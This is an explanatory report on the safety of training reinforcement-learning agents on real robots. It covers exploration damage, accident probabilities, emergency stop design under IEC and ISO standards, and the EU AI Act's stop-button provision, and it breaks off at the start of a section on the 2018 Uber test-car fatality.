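# Reinforcement learning on real robots: the danger of untrained agents and the human stop as a safeguard

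## How a robot learns by trial and error, and what its supervisor can do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical score for the result, and changing its behaviour to score higher. Its best-known successes came in games such as backgammon and Go, but researchers have also used it on physical robots since the 1990s. The learning program, or agent, then controls the robot's movements and has to try them before it has any evidence of their effects. Some of these trials break the robot, damage its surroundings or hurt people. The oldest protection is a human supervisor who watches the robot during training and can intervene, most simply by pressing a stop button.

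### A four-legged robot learns to walk

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot with three motors in each leg, to walk in about 20 minutes with no prior training in simulation. Twenty times a second, the agent receives a description of the robot's state: how far the body tilts, how fast it moves and turns, the angle and speed of every joint, which feet touch the ground, and the previous action. It then picks an action, a target angle for each of the twelve joints, and a low-level controller drives the motors towards those targets. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward is 1 when the robot's forward speed is between a target speed and twice that speed, and lower outside that range, down to zero, with a small deduction for turning.

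An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training changes that rule. An untrained agent is one whose policy is still random, or still poor for the task and the machine. For the first thousand steps, about a minute, the A1's agent picked joint targets at random from the permitted range. Then it began to update its policy after every action. At first the robot mostly shuffled backwards. After five minutes it inched forward unsteadily, after ten it took large steps but couldn't keep its balance, and after fifteen it settled on a more cautious gait that kept it upright.

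An episode is one attempt at the task. The A1's episodes ended when its body rolled or pitched by more than 30 degrees, which in practice meant a fall. Before the next episode, the robot has to return to a starting position, which is called a reset. Smith and colleagues used a separate, previously trained program to get the A1 back on its feet.

Small choices in the reward can greatly affect what a robot learns. In early runs the researchers measured forward speed relative to the robot's body, and the robot learned to dive, because a robot pitching onto its head moves quickly in the direction its front is pointing. They fixed this by measuring speed along the ground instead.

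The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which fits on one line:

(S, A, p, r, γ, ρ₀)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions; p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; r(s, a) is the reward; γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1; and ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The danger arises because the agent does not know p and has to learn what its actions do by trying them.

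The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead, which on the A1 is five seconds, counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The expected discounted sum from a given state onwards, for an agent that follows policy π, is the value function:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

A robot that lunges forward at the target speed earns full reward at that instant, but the value of its state is low if it is about to fall. The agent cannot compute the value function without knowing p, so it learns an estimate from experience. This estimate, Q(s, a), is the value it expects from taking action a in state s. The agent corrects Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and shifts the policy towards actions with a higher Q.

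On-policy learning methods evaluate the behaviour the robot carries out, while off-policy methods can learn about one policy from data that another policy, or a person, produced. Off-policy methods are common on hardware because they can reuse old data, and the A1's agent used one. But Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, got both kinds to work on a 1.2-kilogram walking robot within about an hour.

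### Why anyone trains on the real machine

A fall in a simulator does no damage. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that the worst that can happen there is that someone restarts the program. Simulation is also fast. Smith and colleagues cite another controller for the A1 that needed 1.2 billion steps of training, roughly four and a half months of experience, which a suitable simulator can produce in a day. Why, then, put an untrained agent on a real machine?

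No simulator matches a real robot exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists the differences. Simulators usually treat a robot's limbs as rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. They reduce contact to points and springs. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces the available motor torque. A policy can score well in simulation by exploiting these errors. Lupu and colleagues found that one simulated policy earned a high reward by jittering the robot's feet at high frequency to slide forward, which the physical robot could not reproduce. In a separate test, they ran ten simulated policies on the real robot. All of them walked in the right direction, but the one that had been fastest in simulation came sixth. Finding the best policy therefore requires comparing candidates on hardware, even if all the learning took place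 in simulation.

A robot's hardware also changes with use. During training, the Open Ant wore holes in its feet, and the dust it ground off a wooden floor changed the friction under them. *Position* (2026) argues that agents should keep learning after deployment, partly because their hardware degrades and they encounter things that weren't in the simulator.

The case for training on a real robot is stronger for some tasks than for others. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported a four-legged robot that learned to walk in two hours without a simulator, and recommended hardware training for systems that are hard to model, such as robots on varied terrain or robots that handle deformable objects. The advice about terrain is now dated. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, policies for legged locomotion now routinely move from simulation to the robot with no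 further training, but tasks that depend on contact, deformation or vision typically still need some real data. However, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) still lists approximations in physics and rendering as a limit on direct transfer. The two surveys are compatible if the first is describing ordinary walking and the second long-term work in unstructured places. Either way, an engineer who only wanted an A1 to cross a room would probably not train it from scratch on the robot today. The need for hardware training comes more from robots that grasp and assemble things.

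Engineers now often train a policy in simulation first, or have it imitate human demonstrations, and then let it improve on the real robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three robots. The researchers chose this approach because they considered learning from scratch on hardware likely to be "highly unsafe" as well as slow.

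Such a head start removes a lot of flailing, but a person standing next to the robot still can't treat the agent as trained. In experiments by As and colleagues, a robot arm that lifted cubes reliably in simulation found the real cube but often failed to grasp or lift it. A remote-controlled race car that parked correctly in simulation overshot its goal on the real floor. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring policies from simulation to real robots can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people nearby.

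Further learning can at first make matters worse. The agent's value estimates come from the simulator, and some are too high for the real machine. The policy shifts towards the overrated actions, which take the robot into states its training covered even less well, where the estimates are worse still. To counter this effect, which As and colleagues call a downward spiral, they correct the value estimates many times before each change to the policy. In their analysis, the error that reaches the policy is proportional to qᴹ, where M is the number of corrections per policy change and q, a number below 1, is the share of the error that remains after each correction. If q were 0.9, one correction would leave 90 per cent of the error and twenty would leave about 12 per cent. With M set to 20 and slower policy changes, the policy improved on all three machines, but it improved on none when it was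 changed after every correction. The arm needed about ten minutes of real training to reach an almost perfect success rate. Until then, its performance in simulation gave the supervisor little help in predicting its next movement.

### The safe exploration problem

Every learning agent has to do some exploration, which means trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know in order to learn from them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem is to ensure that exploratory actions do not have negative or irrecoverable consequences "that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". For example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Exploration is more dangerous for a robot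 helicopter, which can fly into the ground, than for an agent in a video game, which can lose only points.

Common exploration methods ignore this difference. One of the simplest, epsilon-greedy, picks the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action otherwise. Lupu and colleagues used it on their walking robot, which chose a random action about one time in four. Amodei and colleagues suspect that more systematic exploration could do greater harm. A robot that walks left for ten seconds may reach the stairs, whereas random movements would mostly leave it near where it started.

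They also considered having a person check risky actions, but doubted it would work. The agent may explore too often for anyone to keep up, or too fast for anyone to judge. It would also need to recognise which actions are risky enough to ask about, and have something safe to do while it waits for an answer. Ten years later, As and colleagues still needed a human for resets and for safety, and *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), which adapts legged robots with real-world data, leaves the safe collection of such data to future work.

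Not every bad action is a safety problem, though. When the A1 shuffles backwards, it loses some reward, and the agent needs such mistakes to learn from. A catastrophe is an outcome that the supervisor will not accept even once, including at the start of training. Which outcomes count as catastrophes depends on the setting. A fall onto foam tiles is a poor result, but the same fall down a staircase or onto a child is a catastrophe. Leike and colleagues point out that the agent has to learn about unsafe states without visiting them.

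A large negative reward for catastrophes can't prevent the first one, because an agent that learns only from its own experience discovers the penalty by incurring it. The agent may also keep taking the risk after it has learned the penalty. Suppose a fall down the stairs carries a penalty of 100 points. An action with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing the fall then loses 1 point in expectation. The A1 gains that much in a twentieth of a second of good walking, so a slightly faster route along the top step can easily be worth the risk. Leike and colleagues note that later rewards can compensate for a penalty in this way, and that preventing the action altogether can therefore work better.

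### Four ways to intervene

Suppose the A1 is ten minutes into training. It is taking steps too large for it to keep its balance yet, and it is heading for a staircase at the edge of the mats. The supervisor has four options, which differ in when they take effect and how much the agent can learn from them.

When the supervisor presses the stop button, the robot stops carrying out the agent's commands. This gives the agent no information about what it should have done instead. The supervisor has to recognise the danger but doesn't need to know how to get the robot out of it. Some stops deal with minor problems. When the Open Ant caught its legs in its own power and data cables, the experimenter paused the run, untangled the robot, put it back inside its circle and resumed.

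A block prevents the robot from carrying out a dangerous action. If the agent proposes joint targets that would take the A1 over the edge, a safe action, such as returning to a standing pose, replaces them before the motors move. A block comes earlier than a stop, and training can continue without a break. But a person or program has to check every proposal in time, and on the A1 a new one arrives every 50 milliseconds. No person can check that fast, so a program has to do the blocking on a fast robot, unless the robot waits for approval before each move.

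In a takeover, the supervisor steers the robot instead of halting it, for example by using a joystick to walk the A1 away from the stairs, and then hands control back. This intervention gives the agent the most information because it includes an example of what to do, and an off-policy agent can learn directly from that example. It also requires the most skill and equipment. Nobody can set twelve joint angles twenty times a second by hand, so the joystick has to operate an existing walking controller. A takeover is much easier to arrange with a robot arm, because the person can guide the gripper and leave the joints to software.

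When an episode ends, because the robot has fallen or for another reason, a reset returns the robot to its starting position for the next one. A reset comes too late to prevent harm in the episode that just ended, and a person who does it by hand has to come within reach of the machine. Researchers try to reduce the number of resets. Lupu and colleagues had their robot walk back and forth, reversing the rewarded direction whenever it left a circle 30 centimetres in radius, so that nobody had to carry it back from the edge of the arena.

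Interventions do not always fit one category. When the A1 strayed towards the edge of its training area, someone picked it up and moved it. The motors kept running and the episode did not end, so this was neither a stop nor a full reset, and nobody showed the agent a better action. The software detected that no foot was touching the ground, set the reward to zero while the person held the robot, and continued training.

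## How exploration damages machines

Much of the damage that experimenters report from random exploration builds up over thousands of abrupt movements, and a single command seldom breaks a robot. Falls and collisions put sudden loads on parts that have already weakened.

### From a random command to a broken part

Like the A1, the Open Ant receives its commands as target angles for its joints. A controller in each motor converts the gap between the target and the actual angle into torque, or turning force, roughly in proportion:

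τ = K(θ* − θ)

Here θ* is the target angle, θ is the actual angle and K is the stiffness of the joint. Lupu and colleagues measured K by standing one leg on a kitchen scale and pressing it down in small steps. For the stronger of the two motors they tested, K was about 18.6 newton-metres per radian, and the motor can deliver at most 4.1 newton-metres. A target 13 degrees from the joint's current position is therefore enough to require the motor's full torque.

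At the start of training, an agent may pick its targets at random. The Open Ant's hips had a range of 45 degrees, so two targets picked independently differ by 15 degrees on average. If the joint reaches each target before the next one arrives, about half the random commands to a motor like this one require full torque, often in the opposite direction from the previous command.

At each reversal, the gear teeth cross a small gap and knock together on their other faces. The shaking also loosens screws. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) trained two D'Kitty robots, compact four-legged machines with twelve motors each, for 20 hours over three days. Random exploration was hard on the robots, and the researchers had to tighten screws and sometimes replace motors. Losing a screw can also shift its load onto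 the parts around it. When one of the Open Ant's legs broke during a learning run, Lupu and colleagues noticed a missing screw and suspected that this had changed how the leg carried its load.

Producing torque also heats a motor, because torque requires current and the heat in the windings grows with the square of the current. A cheaper version of the Open Ant needs about 0.54 newton-metres at each knee to stand on two bent legs. This is almost twice the 0.28 its motors are suited to in continuous use, so the motors produce roughly four times the heat. In a stress test, a heavy load held the joints still while the motors kept pushing, and after half an hour one knee motor reached 72 degrees Celsius and shut itself down.

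Metal and plastic can also fail under repeated loads much smaller than the one that would break them at once, because each repetition makes small cracks grow a little. Exploration can repeat loads many times within minutes. With one of its two learning methods, the Open Ant carried out 2,000 random commands in about four minutes before its policy began to change. Lupu and colleagues had cut this from the method's default of 5,000, partly to protect the robot. Over the months of development, they still recorded cracked leg housings, a fractured hip cover and a split outer shell, as well as the worn feet. The agent did not cause all the damage, since one leg shell failed after someone overloaded it by hand, and excess thread-locking glue got into a motor.

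In addition to this wear, a fall puts a brief, heavy load on the robot. If a robot drops 10 centimetres and the ground stops it within half a centimetre, the average force on the part that lands is about twenty times the robot's weight.

It is usually hard to tell which of these causes wore out a given part, but one robot allows something close to a controlled comparison. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that plays Atari video games by moving an ordinary joystick with three motors while a camera records the screen. The joystick wore out, which surprised the researchers because people use the same model for long periods without trouble. They traced the wear to a factory setting in the motor controllers that made every movement jerky. The robot moved the stick to the same positions a human player would, but more abruptly.

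### Smoother exploration

The purely random phase is short, but many methods go on adding noise to the policy's commands throughout training. In the standard scheme, the command at step t is

a_t = μ(s_t) + ε_t

where μ(s) is the command the policy prefers in state s, and ε_t is a fresh random number with a typical size, or standard deviation, of σ. Each draw is independent of the last, so the noise alone changes the command by about 1.4σ from one step to the next, even if the robot has not moved. At 20 commands a second and a σ of 5 degrees, a joint receives a jolt of about 7 degrees every 50 milliseconds. The agent gains little from much of this, because a limb is too heavy to follow such quick changes and successive deviations partly cancel out.

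Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, made the noise depend on the robot's state instead:

ε_t = W z(s_t)

z(s) is a list of features that the agent's neural network has learned to extract from the state. W is a table of random numbers that the program redraws every n steps. As long as W stays the same, the same state always gets the same deviation, and similar states get similar ones. A walking robot might lift one knee a little too high throughout a stride, whereas ordinary noise would make the knee tremble around its normal height. The agent can then observe how the higher knee affects the gait. The deviation still jumps whenever the program redraws W.

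A large n wears the gears less, but the agent tries fewer different deviations per minute. Raffin (2025) reports such a trade-off between smoothness and performance in *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, a doctoral thesis that builds on this work.

State-dependent noise gave competitive results on standard control benchmarks, with less wear during training. Raffin, Kober and Stulp also used it to train three real robots directly, including a tendon-driven elastic neck. Their measure of smoothness, the continuity cost, tracks how much the commands change from step to step. It is a reasonable proxy for wear, but it does not measure how many more hours a gearbox would last.

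Smooth noise also doesn't protect the robot's surroundings. An agent that leans slightly left for a whole second puts little strain on its motors but may still reach the stairs. Amodei and colleagues saw this danger in more systematic exploration.

### Hardware that tolerates an untrained agent

The alternative is to build a robot that can withstand rough use. Javed and colleagues did so by running their machine until something failed, then fixing it. They added thread-locking compound when screws worked loose, and bought motors with metal gears when the plastic gears wore out. In one build, the plastic piece connecting a motor to the rest of the robot broke, so they fitted metal pieces instead. All moving parts run on ball bearings, which reduces the friction that wears down 3D-printed plastic.

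The researchers fixed the jerky motion by making the motors respond weakly to the position error at any given moment and strongly to error that accumulates over time. This made the movement smooth, but if something held the joystick back, the accumulated error kept growing, and the current could rise until the motor locked up and needed a manual restart. The researchers therefore added a "high-current reflex", a program that continually checks the current. If it exceeds 1.2 amperes, the program sets the motor's target to its present position and cuts the torque for one millisecond.

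After these changes, the robot ran for weeks with the same joystick and showed no significant wear. In the main experiment, the agent learned six games from scratch. Each run lasted five and a half hours, for a total of about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. However, the paper's acknowledgements thank two people for finding a weak spot in a part that had "repeatedly" broken.

The record is impressive, but the task carried little risk. The agent chooses among 18 fixed joystick positions, so none of its commands can force the stick past its range. Only one choice in 64 is random, or about one every four seconds. The machine also stays in place, with nothing to fall off and only the joystick within reach.

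Walking robots need a larger safety margin. The Open Ant has large motors for its size, and its joint limits keep its legs from hitting one another. Lupu and colleagues call this a straightforward solution and warn that more complex robots could need far more effort. They also made the robot easy to repair. When the leg broke, they fixed it within ten minutes and continued the run. Sharma and colleagues found that they no longer had to replace the D'Kitty's motors if they limited the power to about half the maximum, but a motor limited this way may be too weak for the task.

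### Why the first harmful action gets through

Sturdy parts and smooth commands reduce wear. They protect much less against a single action that does serious harm, such as swinging an arm into a shelf. The agent's learning cannot prevent the first such action.

The agents described so far are mostly model-free: they learn value estimates without learning to predict what an action will do. In the simplest version, the estimates fill a table with one entry for each combination of state and action, and an entry changes only when the agent takes that action in that state. The entry for an untried action still holds its starting value, usually zero. Raffin points out that known values in such a table give no information about states the agent has not seen.

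If two workshops are identical except that a certain arm movement is harmless in the first and breaks the arm in the second, an agent receives the same observations and rewards in both until it makes that movement. Its policy therefore develops in the same way, and it is just as likely to try the movement in the workshop where the arm will break. No improvement in the learning rule changes this, because nothing in the agent's data distinguishes the two workshops. The same is true of agents that learn a predictive model, if they build it only from the same experience.

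The classic proof that a table of estimates converges to the correct values requires the agent to try every action, including harmful ones, in every state infinitely often. A simulated agent can come close to this, but a robot arm can't if it breaks the first time it tries a harmful action.

In practice, agents use neural networks, which generalise. If a robot has scraped its hand on one shelf, its network may also give low values to movements near another shelf. This helps only when the new danger resembles an old one in the features the network uses, and the network can just as easily overrate untried actions. Any other warning must come from knowledge that people supply beforehand, through limits on movement, a simulator, demonstrations or an existing controller.

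An agent with general knowledge of the world can still damage a robot while exploring. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a large language model control real robots by trial and error. The model is not a reinforcement learner in the classical sense, because its parameters stay fixed and it improves only the control programs and notes that it writes for itself. It had presumably read a great deal about furniture, but it still planned a turn on the spot that swung the rear of a wheeled robot into a cabinet. It started checking the area that the base sweeps over only after this collision. On a second robot, an unusual arm posture drove the elbow into a camera, and the model then added a rule about postures. When the wheeled robot squatted to lift a bucket, the load on one wrist became too great and the robot stopped. The operator suggested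 standing up first, and the model kept that as a rule too.

### How many accidents to expect

If p_k is the probability of a damaging event in episode k, the expected number of such events over N episodes is the sum

E = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

If each episode has the same probability p of damaging the robot, N episodes will cause an average of N times p damaging events. With a 5 per cent chance of damage per episode, 2,000 episodes would cause an average of 100.

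Learning usually lowers the probability of an accident. Suppose it is 5 per cent per episode for the first 100 episodes, 1 per cent for the next 400 and 0.1 per cent for the remaining 1,500. The expected numbers of accidents are then 5, 4 and 1.5, or 10.5 in total. Almost half of them occur in the first twentieth of the training, so a supervisor's attention is most useful at the beginning. But the last 1,500 episodes, in which the robot looks competent, are still expected to produce one or two accidents.

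For a catastrophe, the more useful quantity is the chance that it happens at all:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

Even a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per episode adds up to an 18 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe over 2,000 episodes. To keep the total below 1 per cent, the risk per episode has to be below about one in 200,000. A few hundred episodes without a catastrophe are too few to confirm a risk that low.

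Danger does not always decline so neatly in real training. An agent that can barely move mainly endangers its own gears, but once half-trained it can reach other things. The D'Kitty robots learned to stay upright within the first hour, and by the end they fell in only one of 20 test runs. But they shared a walled area four metres square, and as they became better at travelling they were more likely to run into each other. Sharma and colleagues removed one of them about two-fifths of the way through.

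Performance can also collapse without warning. Lupu and colleagues saw the simulated Open Ant drop to almost no reward in some runs and then recover, and saw similar behaviour on the physical robot. They do not know the cause. Agents can also return to actions that earlier penalties had taught them to avoid, which matters most for programs trained to replace the supervisor. Wear also makes damage more likely, because a fall is more likely to break a leg that is already cracked.

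### Robots, property and people

Damage to the robot is the easiest kind to accept, because the experimenters own the machine and can plan for repairs. Damage to property can have less obvious effects. When the arm in the experiments by Huang and colleagues knocked a camera, the system kept reporting the camera's old position, so objects seen through it would have appeared in the wrong place. The language model worked out the new position by comparing images from before and after the collision. It gave up on a second camera, which had moved too far to correct. An agent that failed to notice the shift would have continued to misjudge where objects were, and probably hit more of them.

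The severity of a collision or fall depends heavily on mass and speed. A robot of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², and a fall releases mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height its centre of mass drops. The 1.2-kilogram Open Ant learned to walk at a few centimetres per second. At 4 centimetres per second it has about a thousandth of a joule of kinetic energy, and a 10-centimetre drop releases a little over one joule. A 60-kilogram humanoid walking at one metre per second has 30 joules of kinetic energy, about 30,000 times as much as the Open Ant. If it topples and its centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 470 joules.

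Size alone explains much of the difference. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so a fall releases sixteen times the energy into only eight times as much material. Larger robots therefore damage themselves more easily and are more dangerous to others. Huang and colleagues also used their system to control a simulated humanoid, which learned from its own falls which foot placements were safe for stepping over a bar. Those falls did no damage, but a full-size robot would need a crash mat or a harness for each one, and people would have to stay clear.

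People face the greatest risk when they have to touch the robot. For part of their work, Sharma and colleagues used a program that started the next episode once a person had set the fallen D'Kitty upright. The program sometimes registered the reset as complete too early. With a compact robot, this error mostly spoiled data, which the researchers filtered out. With a heavy arm, the same error would start the arm moving while someone's hands were still on it.

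These experiments provide very little evidence about how often on-robot learning injures people. Researchers report a robot's broken leg because it interrupts the run, but they have less reason to mention a person's bruised finger. The main runs with the D'Kitty, the Open Ant and the Atari machine also total only about 185 hours. Even if nobody was hurt in them, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the injury rate would be about one injury every 60 hours. The robots were small, and one only moves a joystick, so the results provide almost no evidence about the danger of standing next to an untrained humanoid.

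## From seeing danger to a halted robot: the person, the button and the brakes

An agent cannot learn to avoid its first harmful action, so the supervisor has to see that action coming and halt the robot in time. The robot keeps moving while the danger becomes visible and the supervisor recognises it, decides to act and presses the button. It also keeps moving while the signal travels to it and while it brakes.

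### How far the robot travels before it halts

Once the danger is visible, the robot covers this distance before it stands still:

distance = speed × (reaction time + signal delay) + braking distance

Reaction time includes recognising the danger, deciding what to do and moving a finger. If the robot slows at a constant rate, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so the braking distance is half the starting speed times the braking time.

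The robot's speed and the supervisor's reaction time can affect the stopping distance more than the braking time does. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the supervisor takes 0.7 seconds to react, the signal takes 0.1 seconds and the robot brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. It travels 0.8 metres before the brakes act and another 0.15 metres while they do, for a total of 0.95 metres. Halving the braking time would shorten the distance by 7.5 centimetres, but doubling the supervisor's reaction time would lengthen it by 70. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same delays and braking time, the robot would stop within 24 centimetres.

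The formula assumes that the robot's speed stays constant until the brakes act, which is not guaranteed during training. At 20 commands per second, the agent issues 16 more actions in the 0.8 seconds before the press takes effect, all chosen by the policy that alarmed the supervisor. If those actions make the robot accelerate steadily from 1 to 1.8 metres per second, it needs about 1.6 metres to stop with the same brakes. In the earlier example of the A1 walking towards a staircase, the supervisor would have to press the button while the robot was still one or two metres from the edge and might yet turn away by itself.

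A reaction time of 0.7 seconds is also optimistic. An untrained robot constantly lurches and stumbles, usually harmlessly. The supervisor has to recognize the stumble that will end on the stairs, which is harder than responding to a red light.

Even someone who recognises a danger may not press the button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes people walked past, and two briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did. The man died ten days later. Unlike those passers-by, a robot's supervisor has agreed to watch, but a laboratory with several people present can have the same problem if each assumes that someone else will act. It helps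 to make one person responsible for the stop and to keep the button in that person's hand.

### What the button does to the motors

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sets out three categories of stop according to what happens to the motors' power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives short definitions. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once and leaves the machine to come to rest by itself. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on.

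A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts, but cutting the power does not itself brake the robot. If a wheeled robot has no brakes and friction slows it by 0.2 metres per second every second, it will roll another 2.5 metres from a speed of 1 metre per second. A category 1 stop can be much shorter if the motor controllers still work. On the industrial arms covered by ManualsLib's *Safety manual for robot*, the emergency stop can be set to either category.

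A category 2 stop suits a training run with many short pauses, because the robot can resume quickly. According to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety agency, it also causes less wear on the electrical contacts. But the control system must monitor the halted robot and trigger an immediate stop if anything moves. Without such monitoring, only ordinary software keeps the motors still while a person reaches in to untangle a cable.

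*Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard usually called ISO 13850, sets further conditions for an emergency stop. It requires that a single human action start the stop, and that the stop override all other functions in every operating mode. The machine must stay halted until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset alone must not restart it. Nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels another 10 centimetres for every tenth of a second that a supervisor spends wondering whether it will drop what it is holding. ISO began a periodic review of the standard in October 2025, but the 2015 edition remains current.

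On a robot in training, the stop has to override the agent along with the robot's other functions, so its signal should reach the motors without passing through the learning software. If the signal depends on that software and the program freezes, or falls behind while updating its neural networks, it cannot respond to the button in time, and the motors may keep following its last command. A single programming error could also send the robot towards the stairs and disable the button.

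It is also hard to show that such a program is reliable enough. Safety engineers rate a stop function by its probability of failing dangerously in any given hour. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 standard for robot installations sets the default rating for an emergency stop at performance level c, which means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. The default for a protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain triggers automatically, is level d, or fewer than one. Nobody could demonstrate such a rate for a program that training changes many times a second, but a relay in the power supply or a dedicated safety input on the robot's controller is simple enough to test.

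The button a person presses has the lower rating, which fits ISO's treatment of the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace guards and other safeguards. In a factory, a fence and an automatic stop protect people first, and the button is there in case those fail. Robot-learning experiments, however, often rely on the person with the button as the main protection.

Cables get in the way of walking robots, as they did with the Open Ant. If the stop button is wireless instead, the robot must halt automatically when the connection is lost. Otherwise, the supervisor might not discover that the link has failed until they need to stop the robot.

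Unlike a stop button, an enabling switch lets the robot move only while a person holds it. The kind OSHA describes has three positions. The person has to keep it in the middle one, and the robot stops if they let go or squeeze harder, the two ways a startled hand is likely to react. Factories use the switch when someone has to work within reach of a live robot, and they limit the robot's speed to 250 millimetres per second. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from the German accident insurers, combines the switch with hold-to-run control, in which the robot moves only while the person keeps pressing the control. For tests at full speed, it adds a protected position for the person, with at least half a metre between the robot and the fence.

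An enabling switch stops the robot if the supervisor faints or drops the control, but they can hold the switch in the middle position while thinking about something else. It is better suited to a reset, when someone has to approach the robot for a minute, than to hours of training.

### When the stop itself does harm

Cutting a robot's power makes it safe only if it is safe without power. ISO exempts machines from its emergency-stop standard if a stop would not reduce the risk. Some robots that researchers train meet that condition at least part of the time.

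A legged robot stays up only while its motors push its legs against the ground. If the supervisor cuts the A1's power mid-stride, its legs give way and it drops onto its belly. This does little damage on the mats, but at the top of a staircase it could cause the fall the supervisor was trying to prevent. A 60-kilogram humanoid that loses power releases the roughly 470 joules calculated earlier as it falls, and it may land on the person who pressed the button. A drone that loses power 2 metres above the floor hits it at more than 6 metres per second.

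When an arm holding something loses power, its joints may sag and its gripper may open. Factory arms usually have brakes that close when the power goes off, but many cheap research arms have none. ISO notes that some equipment, such as magnetic clamps and braking devices, may have to keep running after an emergency stop. Brakes can also cause harm by holding the arm in place when it has pinned someone against a table. The standard therefore forbids a stop that interferes with freeing a trapped person, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for industrial robots, has a separate clause on moving a robot without drive power.

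A controlled stop avoids many of these problems. The A1 could fold its legs and lie down before its motors lose power, and the drone could land. But these manoeuvres may take a second or more and need a working controller that is independent of the agent. If that controller has failed, the only option is to cut the power.

With a separate button for each kind of stop, the supervisor would have to choose between them in an emergency. That takes time and conflicts with the principle that pressing the button should not require weighing the effects. It is better to use a single button that starts the controlled stop and a timer that cuts the power after, say, one second, whether or not the robot has finished lying down. The delay must be long enough for a working controller to finish but short enough to limit the damage from a faulty one.

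Researchers can also set up the laboratory so that a robot losing power does little harm. A humanoid can hang from a harness, and a drone can fly low over a net. These measures make it easier for the supervisor to press the button early, since a needless stop then wastes a minute or two and does not risk breaking the robot.

### What the standards and the law require

New editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions, they require an emergency stop, a protective stop and a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. They require an enabling function only under certain conditions. They also require a normal stop, for example for the end of a shift, which must not release the load unintentionally. The normal stop is there partly to keep people from using the emergency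 stop for routine pauses, a temptation that also exists in a training run with dozens of interruptions. The standard also has separate clauses on limiting a robot's stopping time and stopping distance, the quantities used in the calculation above.

In September 2026 the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume that it meets the directive's corresponding safety requirements.

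Few of the robots in this report fall clearly within these rules. ISO limits the first part to robots for industrial environments and excludes airborne robots, service robots and consumer products. It also leaves out the hazards of a robot travelling as part of a mobile platform. The standard is a good guide for an arm bolted to a workbench, but it offers little guidance on a walking robot's main hazard, falling over. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively, including humanoids. Its drafters have to define a safe stop for machines that fall when they lose power.

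Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, which Perez quotes, requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Perez objects that such provisions rarely specify what counts as a safe state or who may press the button. For a humanoid in mid-step, the safe state is the harder of the two to specify. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding stop requirements in only seven.

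Most laboratory training falls outside the AI Act's provision because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that let a high-risk robot learn in a customer's warehouse could not rely on it.

Ordinary workplace law is more likely to apply. OSHA reminds employers of their duty to keep the workplace safe and advises a separate risk assessment for every robot application, even when two machines are identical, because their paths and surroundings may differ. Such an assessment normally starts from the movements engineers have programmed. An agent in training has no fixed program and its movements change from hour to hour, so the assessment has to cover everything the robot can physically do within its limits on speed, force and reach.

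### A human monitor who looked away

The best-documented failure of a human monitor comes from road testing. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The operator had much the same task as a robot's supervisor, although the driving system was not a reinforcement-learning agent exploring new actions.

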